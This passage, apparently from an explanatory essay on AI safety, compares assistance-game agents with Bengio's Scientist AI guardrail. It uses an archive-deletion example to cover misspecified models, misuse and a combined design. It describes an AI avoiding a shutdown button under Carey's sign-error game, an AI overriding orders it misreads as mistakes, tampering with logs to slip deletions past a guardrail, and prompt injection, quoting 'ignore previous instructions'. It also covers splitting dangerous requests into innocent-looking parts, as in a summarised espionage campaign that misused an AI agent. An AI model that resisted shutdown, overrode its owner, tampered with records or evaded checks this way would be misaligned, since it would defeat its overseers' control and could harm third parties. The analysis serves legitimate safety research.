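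Later models will also learn from a world that earlier models' answers have changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle in ordinary machine learning, where a model's predictions change the environment that supplies its retraining data. Consequence-invariance rules out this feedback within one training run, but a later run may still learn from records of what earlier answers caused.

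Suppose the system announces a 5% chance of failure for each of a hundred banks like the one in the example, and five of them fail instead of the twenty that would have failed without a forecast. A later Predictor that doesn't account for the effect of the announcements will estimate that such banks fail 5% of the time even without a forecast. A regulator who asks what would happen if nobody read the forecast will then get 5% instead of the correct 20%, and may decide that the banks need no extra capital. The records would include the announcements, so a good Predictor could in principle correct for them. But if every bank received the same forecast, the data contain no bank that went without one, and the Predictor has to rely on what it learned before the forecasts began. Withholding the forecast from a few randomly chosen banks would provide the comparison, but their depositors would have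 to make decisions without it.

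## When the model is wrong: human behaviour and theories of the world

In most of the examples so far, the AI's hypotheses included the truth, so enough evidence would eventually have favoured it. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the AI starts with, and one that starts at zero stays at zero. A model is misspecified when its hypotheses don't include the truth. An assistance-game agent can be wrong in this way about how people behave or what they could want, and a Scientist AI about which theories of the world are possible, and either error can lead to the owner losing the archive.

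### An owner who approves everything

Suppose no second copy of the archive exists, so only the owner's wishes are in doubt. The assistant asks to delete it and waits for an answer, assuming that the owner reads the request and knows what the files are worth, but this owner approves every request.

| | Owner has no use for the archive (0.8) | Owner needs the archive (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
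| What the assistant expects from asking | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| What asking achieves | +10 | −30 | 2 |

Asking is worth 2, the same as deleting without asking. If the assistant wrongly assumes that the owner never errs, it also learns the wrong thing from the approval, lowering its probability that the owner needs the files from 20% to zero. The probability should stay at 20%, because this owner would have approved whether or not they needed the files. Now certain that the files aren't needed, the assistant may also delete the index and the old correspondence, which somebody could have used to reconstruct them.

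People's approval also depends on what they believe about the assistant. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) showed in a human study that priming people with different beliefs about an AI's abilities changes the preferences they state. An owner who thinks the assistant has already looked for a backup will approve a deletion more readily than one who knows it hasn't. A correct model of human behaviour therefore has to include what the person believes about the assistant.

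### Orders that no hypothesis explains

A robot that works out what people want can serve them better than one that follows every order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017) proved this for people who sometimes give bad orders, provided the robot's model is correct. The eventual gain is larger with less rational people, although the robot learns from them more slowly. The paper then tested what happens when the model is wrong.

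In the simulations in "Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017), the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to infer the weights from the person's orders. A robot whose model lacks a feature that the person cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it would with the right model, but eventually still performs as well as possible. "Should Robots be Obedient?" therefore recommends including too many features rather than too few.

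Features missing from an assistant's model can make a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose the assistant assumes that the value of keeping old files is a fixed weight times the number kept. The best plan is then to keep all of them if the weight is positive and none if it is negative. The owner orders it to keep the last seven years and delete the rest, because one law requires the firm to keep recent records and another limits how long it may hold personal data. No weight makes this order the single best option, so the assistant treats it as an error and overrides it.

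A wrong estimate of how reliable people are does less harm, at least for some robots. One simple method picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable and ignores the prior. If the robot's assumed reliability is wrong, all of its weights are too large or too small by the same factor, and the best action stays the same. The fully Bayesian robot, which is optimal when its model is correct, can choose a different action because of the same error, since the assumed reliability determines how much the orders shift it from its prior.

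Reliability that changes from one question to the next doesn't cancel out as neatly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected each human comparison, and adjust the reliability parameter β to match. They report that this produces a more rational model even when the training data contain strongly biased preferences. A similar method could treat an approval clicked within half a second as weak evidence. The language model's judgments would then be part of the model of the human, and they could also be wrong.

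Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed the order if that had been its only evidence. A robot that uses the simple method and has the right features should nearly always follow a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing. In that case, the robot obeys every later order. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

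The check can miss errors in how the robot represents actions. Ryan Carey's counterexample, in a paper discussed below, can be adapted to the archive. Suppose the assistant's software records "move to cheap storage" and "delete" as the same action, "remove from disk", and carries it out by deleting. During the trial period, the owner keeps ordering the files to be moved. The assistant predicts "remove from disk" every time and passes with a perfect score. It then acts on its own and deletes the files.

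### A sign error

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has the right set of possible reward functions and only has to learn which one applies. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error breaks this assumption.

In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 to the person if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and a safe action is worth 1 in both cases. The two values of θ are equally likely. There is a 90% chance that the AI has the correct reward function. Otherwise, a sign error makes the risky action appear to be worth 54 when θ is 1. The faulty AI prefers the risky action under both values of θ, so neither an order from the person nor perfect knowledge of θ can change its choice.

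The harmful combination, a faulty AI with θ equal to 1, occurs 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so even if every other case gave the maximum, the expected payoff would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. The person therefore can't make the game worth playing. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because the faulty AI expects a higher payoff from continuing.

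Hard-coding the AI to obey the button helps. The person orders the safe action, a working AI complies, and the person shuts down an AI that doesn't, which yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will avoid the point at which the button works if it can. Carey tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working AI shut itself down, so the game yields nothing. A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise have received works only if avoiding the button slightly lowers the AI's total reward. If avoiding the button slightly raises it instead, perhaps because the AI finds another use for the button's hardware, the AI avoids the button.

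The same error in the archive assistant would turn the −30 for deleting needed files into +30. Deletion would then look good whatever the owner wanted, and it would look better if the owner said "I need those files."

A defender of assistance games can fairly object that a sign error would ruin almost any design. Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for the case in which every other precaution has failed, so it should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contains an error. He recommends a small module that engineers can verify separately, and an AI that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system could fit within the assistance-game framework.

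The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the shutdown button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot's willingness to override people is desirable, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a flaw, as Carey argues. *Human Control* (2023) concluded that no existing algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples.

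### How much error reward inference can tolerate

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model produces a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models tolerate.

A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no error about how they behave. The noisily rational model still correctly identifies the best actions as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often, by any margin. Ranking every possible policy correctly is a stricter requirement, and the model can then be wrong only about β. The owner who approves everything violates even the looser condition, because approval is that owner's most frequent response when the files are needed.

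Both results assume that the AI knows how the person's actions affect the world and how much the person discounts the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that any error in the discount factor or in the model of how the world responds to actions, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which they consider very large. Two years earlier, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking of policies.

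Some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour. For example, a reward function might pay 980 when the firm puts an archive into storage and charge 1,000 when it takes the archive out a month later. To someone who values next month's rewards at 98% of this month's, the two amounts cancel exactly (980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0), so adding them doesn't change what that person does. An AI that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the owner's reward function includes them. If the owner's real discount factor is 0.99, storing the archive for a month appears to cost 10 (980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10). If the amounts were a hundred times larger, the apparent cost would be 1,000. Behaviour doesn't limit how large the amounts can be, so a difference of 0.01 in the discount factor can produce an error of any size. Published estimates of how people discount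 the future differ by far more than 0.01.

They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to very wrong conclusions, even if the human model is otherwise right. Some of these wrong conclusions do little harm, however. With β = 0.1, an owner who values a deletion at +0.1 allows it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it at −0.1 allows it 49.75% of the time. The two owners behave almost identically but have opposite wishes. The distance between those wishes is therefore large, but neither owner loses much if the AI confuses them.

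The theorems also describe the worst case. A learner that favours reward functions with small values would have no basis for inferring a payment of 980 and a charge of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but note that the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found that a small bias can cause a large error, but only by placing the bias on exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then proved that, under an assumption called strong log-concavity, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model:

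average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The number c measures how sharply the probability of a person's behaviour falls as the assumed wishes move away from the ones that best explain it. The error in the human model is a relative entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts data from another. If the bound applies, every improvement in the human model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and recordings of real people. In these tests, small errors in the human model didn't produce large errors in the inferred reward.

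Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption as opaque. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, since two reward functions with tiny values can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The theorem doesn't cover the owner who approves everything, because the probability of approval is the same whatever the owner wants. It therefore doesn't fall as the assumed wishes change, and the condition on c fails. The hopeful result covers people whose choices are distorted but still depend smoothly on their wishes, not people whose choices carry no information.

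### A lost backup that no theory includes

The guardrail can fail in a similar way. Suppose the owner needs the archive, and the system considers only two theories, both of which assume that the second machine still holds a copy. In one theory, staff switch the machine on most days, and the probability that deletion causes a permanent loss is 0.002. In the other, they switch it on about every other day, and the probability is 0.001. Each theory has a prior and a posterior of one half. At δ = 0.1, the harm bound is:

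(0.5 × 0.002) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.02

A guardrail with a 5% threshold approves the deletion. The sharper bound is the highest risk predicted by any sufficiently plausible theory, and it is even lower, at 0.2%. But somebody wiped the second machine last spring, so the loss is certain.

The bound requires the true theory to have a prior above zero, as Bengio and colleagues state. The derivation divides by that prior, so a prior of zero gives no finite bound. The calculation above gives 2% only because it uses the prior of a false theory.

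More data doesn't repair this. Suppose a meter records whether the second machine draws power each day. The two theories predict power on 60% and 50% of days. In fact, a colleague now uses the wiped machine for something else on three days out of ten. After 100 days, the meter has recorded power on 30 of them. These data are about 26,000 times more probable under the 50% theory than under the 60% theory, so the posterior for the 50% theory rises above 99.99%, while the harm bound stays at 2%.

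More generally, Bengio and colleagues point out that if the observations are independent draws from the same source and no theory is true, the posterior converges on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which are those that predict the observations least badly. These theories may still predict other things badly. Here, the theory that fits the meter best also predicts the lowest risk of losing the files.

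Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety theorem inherits this limitation, because it measures danger by the posterior.

### Theories that fit until it matters

Even when the true theory is on the list, a false one can match it on every observation. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a system learns what counts as harm. In the true theory, the harm variable represents whether harm has happened, whereas in a rival theory it represents whether somebody has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. If the records fail, through tampering or for any other reason, the data come from the faulty recording process and the evidence shifts towards the rival.

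For the archive, "the firm lost files" and "the firm's log shows a loss" would be two such theories. To delete files without triggering the guardrail, a program could disable the log. Bengio and colleagues propose setting α, the cut-off for keeping a theory, very low. Both theories then remain under consideration until the records first fail, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This wouldn't help after an undetected failure, because the system would treat the faulty records as genuine evidence.

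In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the possibility that intelligent beings described by a theory could exploit a prior that favours short theories. Such a prior gives some weight to short programs that describe entire universes. These programs can be short because they only have to specify simple laws from which the beings arise. The beings might have aims of their own and work out that somebody is using such a prior to make decisions. They could make their program's output match all the data so far, so that it gains weight, and then make it give misleading and harmful predictions when that suits them. The argument is speculative, and it concerns an idealised prior, covering all programs, which no computer can calculate exactly.

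Suppose the hostile theory is 20 bits shorter than the true one and equally accurate so far. It is then about a million times more probable, so it almost completely determines the estimate of a guardrail that averages over theories. If it predicts that a deadly action is safe, the guardrail's estimated probability of harm will be close to zero.

The sharper harm bound holds up better because its proof depends only on the prior of the true theory. As long as the true theory stays in the set, a hostile theory can't lower the highest predicted risk. But if the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ = 0.1, α would have to be below one in ten million to keep it there. The set would then probably contain many odd theories, and a hostile one could still block any harmless action by predicting disaster.

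### Widening the hypotheses, and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the missing hypothesis. If the system had given a prior of only 1% to the theory that somebody wiped the second machine and now uses it on three days out of ten, the meter readings would have raised that theory's probability to about 99%. Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features follows the same logic. But designers have to either think of the hypothesis or use a class broad enough to include hypotheses nobody thought of. A broad class gives each theory a smaller prior, which loosens the harm bound, and it includes more theories that fit the data by accident. In models of human behaviour, it also includes more pairs of wishes and biases that explain the same behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be the original difficulty.

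Pessimism means giving extra weight to the worse possibilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in a learned reward, as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. It discusses one response, which is to penalise actions where the reward estimate is less trustworthy. This protects against a truth that the system considers unlikely, but not against one that it has excluded. The more pessimistic of the two backup theories still predicts a risk of only 0.2%. Likewise, an assistant that has ruled out "the owner needs the files" after an uninformed approval has no bad possibility left to give extra weight to.

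Imprecise probabilities might do better, because they let a system use a range where it has no basis for a single number. A theory could specify that a backup ran in March and leave open what has happened to the machine since. Its predicted risk would be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and a cautious guardrail would use the upper end. A partial theory like this can be true even when every complete theory on the list is false. Among their open problems, Bengio and colleagues mention the related possibility that bounds based on partial explanations might remove the need to give positive weight to a completely correct model. But wide ranges would block many harmless actions until somebody narrowed them, for instance by opening a few files on the second machine.

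A system can also check whether any of its hypotheses fits the data. Under the better of the two backup theories, 30 or fewer days with power out of 100 would happen about once in 25,000 times. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit, because it always adds up to 100% however badly all the theories do. The system can detect it by comparing each theory's predictions with the data, and the guardrail could then refuse to give a bound. But such a check only finds errors that affect the observations. If the colleague had used the wiped machine every other day, the meter readings would have fitted the favoured theory perfectly.

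Another option is to help people without estimating their rewards. In 2024, Vivek Myers, Anca Dragan and others proposed training assistants to increase the influence that a person's own actions have over what happens. Such an assistant would tend to compress the archive and keep the owner's choices open, whether or not the owner's approvals are informative. But it still has to predict which actions keep choices open. If its model of the world wrongly includes a copy on the second machine, it will predict that deleting the archive leaves the owner's choices unchanged. It would also be a poor helper to an owner who wants the archive gone.

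Skalse and Abate suggest combining behaviour with other sources of data, and examining a learned reward function carefully before using it. For the archive, the simplest way to get other data is to ask the owner why the files can go. If the owner replies "they're all duplicates of what our accountant has", somebody can check that reason, whereas a click on "approve" gives no reason to check.

### Which error is easier to notice, and which does more damage

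A wrong theory of the world is usually easier to notice, because people can compare its forecasts with what happens. Within 100 days, the meter showed that both backup theories were wrong. Opening the second machine would have shown this in a minute.

A wrong model of human behaviour can be very hard to detect, because the system can explain surprising behaviour by revising its estimate of what the person wants. Take the noisily rational model with β = 0.1, and suppose the assistant expects the owner to need 20% of the files it proposes to delete. It should then expect the owner to approve about 59% of its proposals. Ten approvals in a row would happen about 0.5% of the time, which should raise suspicion. But if the assistant can also revise the 20%, it will conclude that this owner needs hardly any of the files, and the approvals will no longer seem unlikely. It will soon be confident enough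 to stop asking. In Skalse and Abate's framework, the learner finds a reward function that explains the observed behaviour perfectly under its mistaken model, so testing how well the model fits would not reveal the error.

To expose this error, a designer needs to ask a question whose right answer somebody already knows. The designer could have the assistant propose deleting this month's payroll, which it would not actually do, and see whether the owner objects. Frequent tests might annoy the owner, but a single approval would show that this owner's approvals are weak evidence of what the owner wants.

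For equally capable systems, an error in the model of human behaviour also looks more serious than an error in a theory of the world. An agent with a wrong model of human behaviour actively pursues the wrong aim, as in the earlier case of reversed wishes, while a guardrail with a wrong theory only lets through harmful actions that others propose.

That difference shrinks when the guardrail checks a capable agent. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. An agent rewarded for freeing disk space will soon propose deleting many supposedly backed-up files if the guardrail does not block such deletions. A guardrail that lacks the one theory in which a new pathogen spreads through the air could also do far more damage than an assistant that is wrong about somebody's filing preferences.

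An assistance-game agent can also be wrong about both human behaviour and the world. It needs a model of the world to distinguish an owner who doesn't care about the files from one who believes that another copy exists, so a wrong theory of the world can also mislead it about what the owner wants.

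## Misuse: serving a particular person or answering anyone's questions

In the earlier sections, the archive's owner meant well, and harm came from an AI that misunderstood the owner or the world. An AI that understands both perfectly can still do harm if its user wants it to. An assistant built to serve one person pursues that person's aims, including the bad ones. Scientist AI's Predictor doesn't serve a particular person, but anyone who can ask it questions can use the answers to do harm.

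### An owner who wants to hurt someone

Suppose the archive holds the personnel file of a former employee, and the owner, who resents them, tells the assistant to post the file online. It doesn't help for the assistant to ask the owner first, because the owner does want this. The assistance game protects the person whose reward it contains, and it doesn't contain the former employee's.

Russell's first principle is that the machine should realise human preferences, but it does not specify whose. In *Human Compatible* he argues that a robot loyal to a single owner would cause trouble even if the owner were merely indifferent to other people. In his example, a robot delays an official's plane so that its owner can keep a dinner engagement. Requiring the robot to obey the law would help, but a capable machine will tend to find loopholes in any rule that stands in its way.

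He therefore considers a robot that serves everyone. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under assumptions that include everyone holding the same beliefs about the world, a machine acting for a group must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights. If they were equal, the robot would abandon its owner's housework to help strangers in greater need, and few people would buy it.

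Adding up preferences also means adding up malicious ones. Russell's model of how people care about each other looks like this for two people:

Alice's utility = Alice's own well-being + C × Bob's well-being

C is positive if Alice cares about Bob, zero if she is indifferent, and negative if his misfortune pleases her. Suppose posting the file lowers the former employee's utility by 40, and the owner, whose C is −0.5, gains only satisfaction from that harm. Posting is then worth −0.5 × −40 = 20 to the owner. If three partners own the firm and each has C = −0.5, it is worth 60 to them in total.

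| How the assistant values posting the file | One resentful owner | Three resentful partners |
|---|---|---|
| It counts only the owners | 20 | 60 |
| It counts everybody's preferences | 20 − 40 = −20 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| It counts everybody but ignores pleasure in another's loss | −40 | −40 |

An AI that counts everybody's preferences protects the former employee from one enemy, but the preferences of three enemies together outweigh the employee's. Harsanyi held that goodwill towards one person never obliges anyone to help that person hurt another, and Russell agrees that designers can reasonably give no weight to preferences for hurting others.

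To apply this rule, the assistant must know people's motives. The owner might give the same instruction because the file documents a fraud, and an owner who knows the rule has a reason to claim a public interest. Russell also points out that envy and pride have the same mathematical form as malice, since someone who wants to be richer than the neighbours gains when the neighbours lose. Such wishes are so common that ignoring them all would leave out much of what people care about.

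### Partners who disagree

Even people without malice can mislead an assistant that serves several of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang, Russell and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that acts for a group. The robot combines the members' rewards using a rule the designers choose, such as adding them or looking only at the worst-off member. Each person still tries to maximise their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and a person may gain by hiding what they want.

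Suppose three partners have the following utilities for what happens to the archive. Each row adds up to 1, as Fickinger and colleagues also assume, so nobody gains influence just by having stronger feelings overall.

| Partner | Delete | Compress | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The assistant asks each partner for a favourite, follows the majority and breaks ties at random. If all three answer honestly, every option gets one vote, and Ada can expect (0.6 + 0.4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.33. If she asks for compression instead, it wins with two votes and she gets 0.4. The firm ends up with the option with the lowest total because Ada, who preferred the one with the highest, had a reason to hide her preference. The assistant also learns something false about Ada, which it may act on later.

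A cleverer way of counting votes can't remove the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a deterministic voting method allows more than two outcomes and doesn't let one voter decide, some voter's best vote can depend on how the others vote. Fickinger and colleagues show that this applies to a robot that learns from demonstrations, provided the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does afterwards. Each demonstration is then in effect a vote on the robot's behaviour. Gibbard's later theorem on voting methods that use chance leaves few other options. The partners could draw lots and let the winner decide, which makes honesty safe but ignores how strongly the others feel.

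Fickinger and colleagues also tried to manipulate a standard inverse reinforcement learning method in a simulated 5 × 6 grid. Two simulated people each gave one demonstration, and the robot inferred a single reward function from both. The first person did best by demonstrating honestly when their interests overlapped, but did better by taking a misleading path when the second person cared only about something the first was indifferent to.

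Their remedy is to have people live with the results of their demonstrations, so that lying leaves them worse off. Suppose Ada first applies her choice to a batch of her own files, with the same utilities. Honesty gives her 0.6 from the batch and about 0.33 from the vote, 0.93 in all. Asking for compression gives her 0.4 twice, or 0.8, so she has no reason to lie. If her utilities for deleting and compressing were 0.51 and 0.49, she would have to handle eight batches before honesty gave her more than lying. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the number of demonstrations needed rises as a person's first and second choices get closer in value. While people are giving these demonstrations, the assistant isn't yet doing what is best for the group.

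Honesty about favourites isn't enough either. The three honest votes above tie, although the totals are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. Fickinger and colleagues show that a robot serving one person who always demonstrates their favourite can learn to act perfectly, but a robot serving several such people can go on choosing badly forever. They therefore propose that the robot hand control to one person at a time and carry out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before, which gets people to reveal their whole ranking. In the worst case, the best possible total may still be larger than the group's total by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

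These results concern simple problems, and the authors describe the general problem as open. They also assume that the robot gives weight to every preference it learns. If the robot instead ignores malicious preferences, as Russell suggests, a malicious partner again has a reason to misstate what they want.

### The same answer for everyone

A question-answering system doesn't have to decide whose side to take. An owner who has lost the password to an encrypted backup and an extortionist who has stolen a copy of it may both ask how likely a certain method is to open it. An honest Predictor gives them the same probability.

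In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues list ways people could misuse Scientist AI. A user could apply its theories to designing biological weapons or explosives, or have it help with mass manipulation, for instance by tailoring propaganda to sway an election or modelling how voters would respond to attempts to suppress the opposition. A user could also turn it into an agent with the kind of question loop described earlier.

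The proposed defence is a guardrail in which another instance of Scientist AI checks questions and answers. The 2026 version uses the log-odds test described earlier. Suppose one in every 200 people who ask about the backup is an extortionist, who succeeds 50% of the time with the answer and 10% of the time without it. Answering raises the probability of harm per question from 0.05% to 0.25%, a fivefold increase, or 1.6 in log-odds. This exceeds both thresholds in the earlier example (0.5 and 1.5), so the Scaffold would withhold the answer.

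The 199 honest askers get no answer. Making extortionists rarer changes little, because the rule measures the relative increase in risk. With one extortionist in 20,000 askers, the risk would still rise fivefold, unless it was below the floor the designers use to keep the logarithms finite. The check works far better if it can use information about who is asking.

An attacker can also split a dangerous question into parts. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but together they could multiply the odds of harm by about 55. Bengio and colleagues mention that a deployment could have a total risk budget, which it would use up as it releases answers. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the Scaffold would have to track the running total, and an attacker with ten identities could start ten separate totals.

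People could also misuse the Predictor by asking questions with false premises. If a question assumes something impossible, such as that a backup both exists and doesn't, the conditional probability has no correct value and training doesn't determine what the Predictor will answer. The 2025 proposal would reject questions with impossible or very improbable premises, including some sensible questions about rare disasters.

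The 2026 safety theorem covers a Predictor running behind its guardrail, but only for harm from the Predictor's own errors. It excludes deliberate misuse by people and adversarial questions. Its authors do expect some resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI will read. After contextualization, "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, and the system has no reason to obey it. They acknowledge that an attack on the contextualization step could still succeed.

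LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states the exclusions plainly, but also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim is plausible for hidden goals, since a Predictor that manipulated people would have to give wrong answers, but it is false for misuse, because an attacker gains more from a correct answer than from a wrong one.

### How much answers have helped novices

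*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether an AI's answers can help untrained people do dangerous work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet and the leading language models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests.

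Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through each procedure. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

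Few participants in either group finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The true ratio between the groups' completion rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, completion would rise from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of 1.1 in log-odds. A guardrail would withhold help that useful if its threshold were 0.5 but release it if the threshold were 1.5. The trial can't show which side of a threshold the models fall on, and completing harmless exercises is very different from causing harm.

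*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, by contrast, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from the two studies that models may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

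There is little evidence on newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise, with no laboratory work, in which ten people used Reflection's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. Reflection concluded that neither gave novices material help. That conclusion is too firm for a study with twenty participants and one large outlier, and since both groups had a model, the comparison doesn't show how they would have done without one. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

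No one in these studies used anything like Scientist AI, which might help novices more than the language models did, given why they struggled. In the wet-lab trial, the models often proposed incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. With calibrated probabilities, a beginner would know which suggestions to trust, but would still have to learn the manual skills, for which both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any language model.

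### An agent that worked for spies

AI agents have already been misused in a real attack. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected suspicious activity that it later identified as a spying operation. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. SecureWorld's summary, *Anthropic* (2025), reports that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80–90% of the intrusion process against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, reports that the attackers breached a small number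 of their targets. These figures come from Anthropic's own investigation.

The campaign shows that people can use a capable agent against third parties even when its developer has trained it to refuse. It doesn't test an assistance game, because nobody designed Claude to keep explicit probabilities over what its user wants. An agent that served only the attackers and was unsure what they wanted would have asked them which database to copy first. An agent that gave weight to everyone's preferences would have had a reason to protect the targets, but only if it realised that the attackers were lying about doing security testing, since real testing helps the organisation being tested.

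Attackers who split an intrusion into innocent-looking tasks are using the same tactic as the ten-part question, and the guardrail in Bengio's programme could also miss the attack if it judged each command separately. The campaign doesn't show whether a better estimate of harm would have caught the attack.

### Access, identity, thresholds and law

Whoever wants to prevent misuse can intervene at several points, which work differently for the two designs.

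| Point of control | Assistant that acts for someone | Predictor that answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which accounts, files and tools the assistant can reach | Who may ask, how often, and about which subjects |
| Identity | Whose wishes the assistant should serve | Which questions come from the same person, and whether that person has a good reason to ask |
| Threshold | None in the basic game; the weight on other people's interests has to do this work | The predicted increase in harm above which the Scaffold withholds an answer |
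| Law | Liability for what the assistant does to others | Duties to check questions and answers, and penalties for misuse |

Controlling access is the strongest protection against misuse while a company runs the system on its own computers, because the company can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. This protection fails if somebody steals or publishes the model. Scientist AI's guardrail is easy to inspect because it is separate from the Predictor, but this also makes it easy to remove, since anyone with a copy can run the Predictor without the Scaffold. If an assistant has instead learned in training to give weight to other people's interests, that safeguard is harder to remove, though someone with enough computing power could retrain the assistant.

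Identity checks would help an owner who has lost a password or a researcher who studies dangerous pathogens, since a guardrail would otherwise treat them like the average person asking. But the checks also require honest people to give up privacy, and they don't stop someone with a convincing false identity.

A threshold protects the public only if the operator wants it to. Bengio and colleagues anticipate that someone might turn the system into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes. Such an operator would set the threshold high or switch the check off. An assistance-game agent has the same weakness, because its maker chooses whose preferences count. Bengio and colleagues therefore write that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, and they call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties. Treaties matter most in cases like the espionage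 campaign, where the laws that bind the AI company don't apply to the government that Anthropic believes sponsored the attackers.

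## Putting both kinds of uncertainty in one system

The basic assistance game does not protect people whose wishes the reward leaves out, and a Predictor gives no reason to choose one action over another. In a combined system, an assistant that is unsure of its owner's goal could propose actions, and the Predictor could estimate how likely each one is to cause harm. The Scaffold would then decide whether the system acts, asks or refuses.

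### One request, step by step

Suppose the archive contains two sorts of file. The old project files exist nowhere else, and only the owner knows whether they matter. The tax records are files the law requires the firm to keep, and the old log reports a backup of them on the second machine. The designers define harm as the permanent loss of records that the firm must keep by law. When the owner asks for more space, the system goes through five steps:

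1. The assistant picks the action with the highest expected value under its beliefs about the owner's wishes, which is to delete the archive.
2. The Scaffold gets two estimates from the Predictor: the probability of harm if the assistant deletes the archive, and the probability under a cautious default, such as leaving the files alone. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail for an agent needs a default of this kind.
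3. If deletion is too dangerous, the Scaffold refuses and gives the reason. The assistant can then propose something else, such as compressing the files.
4. If the danger is lower but the owner's wishes or the facts are still in doubt, the system asks.
5. The assistant and the Predictor both take the answer into account, and the Scaffold repeats the check before anything happens. An answer can contain bad news, for instance that somebody sold the second machine.

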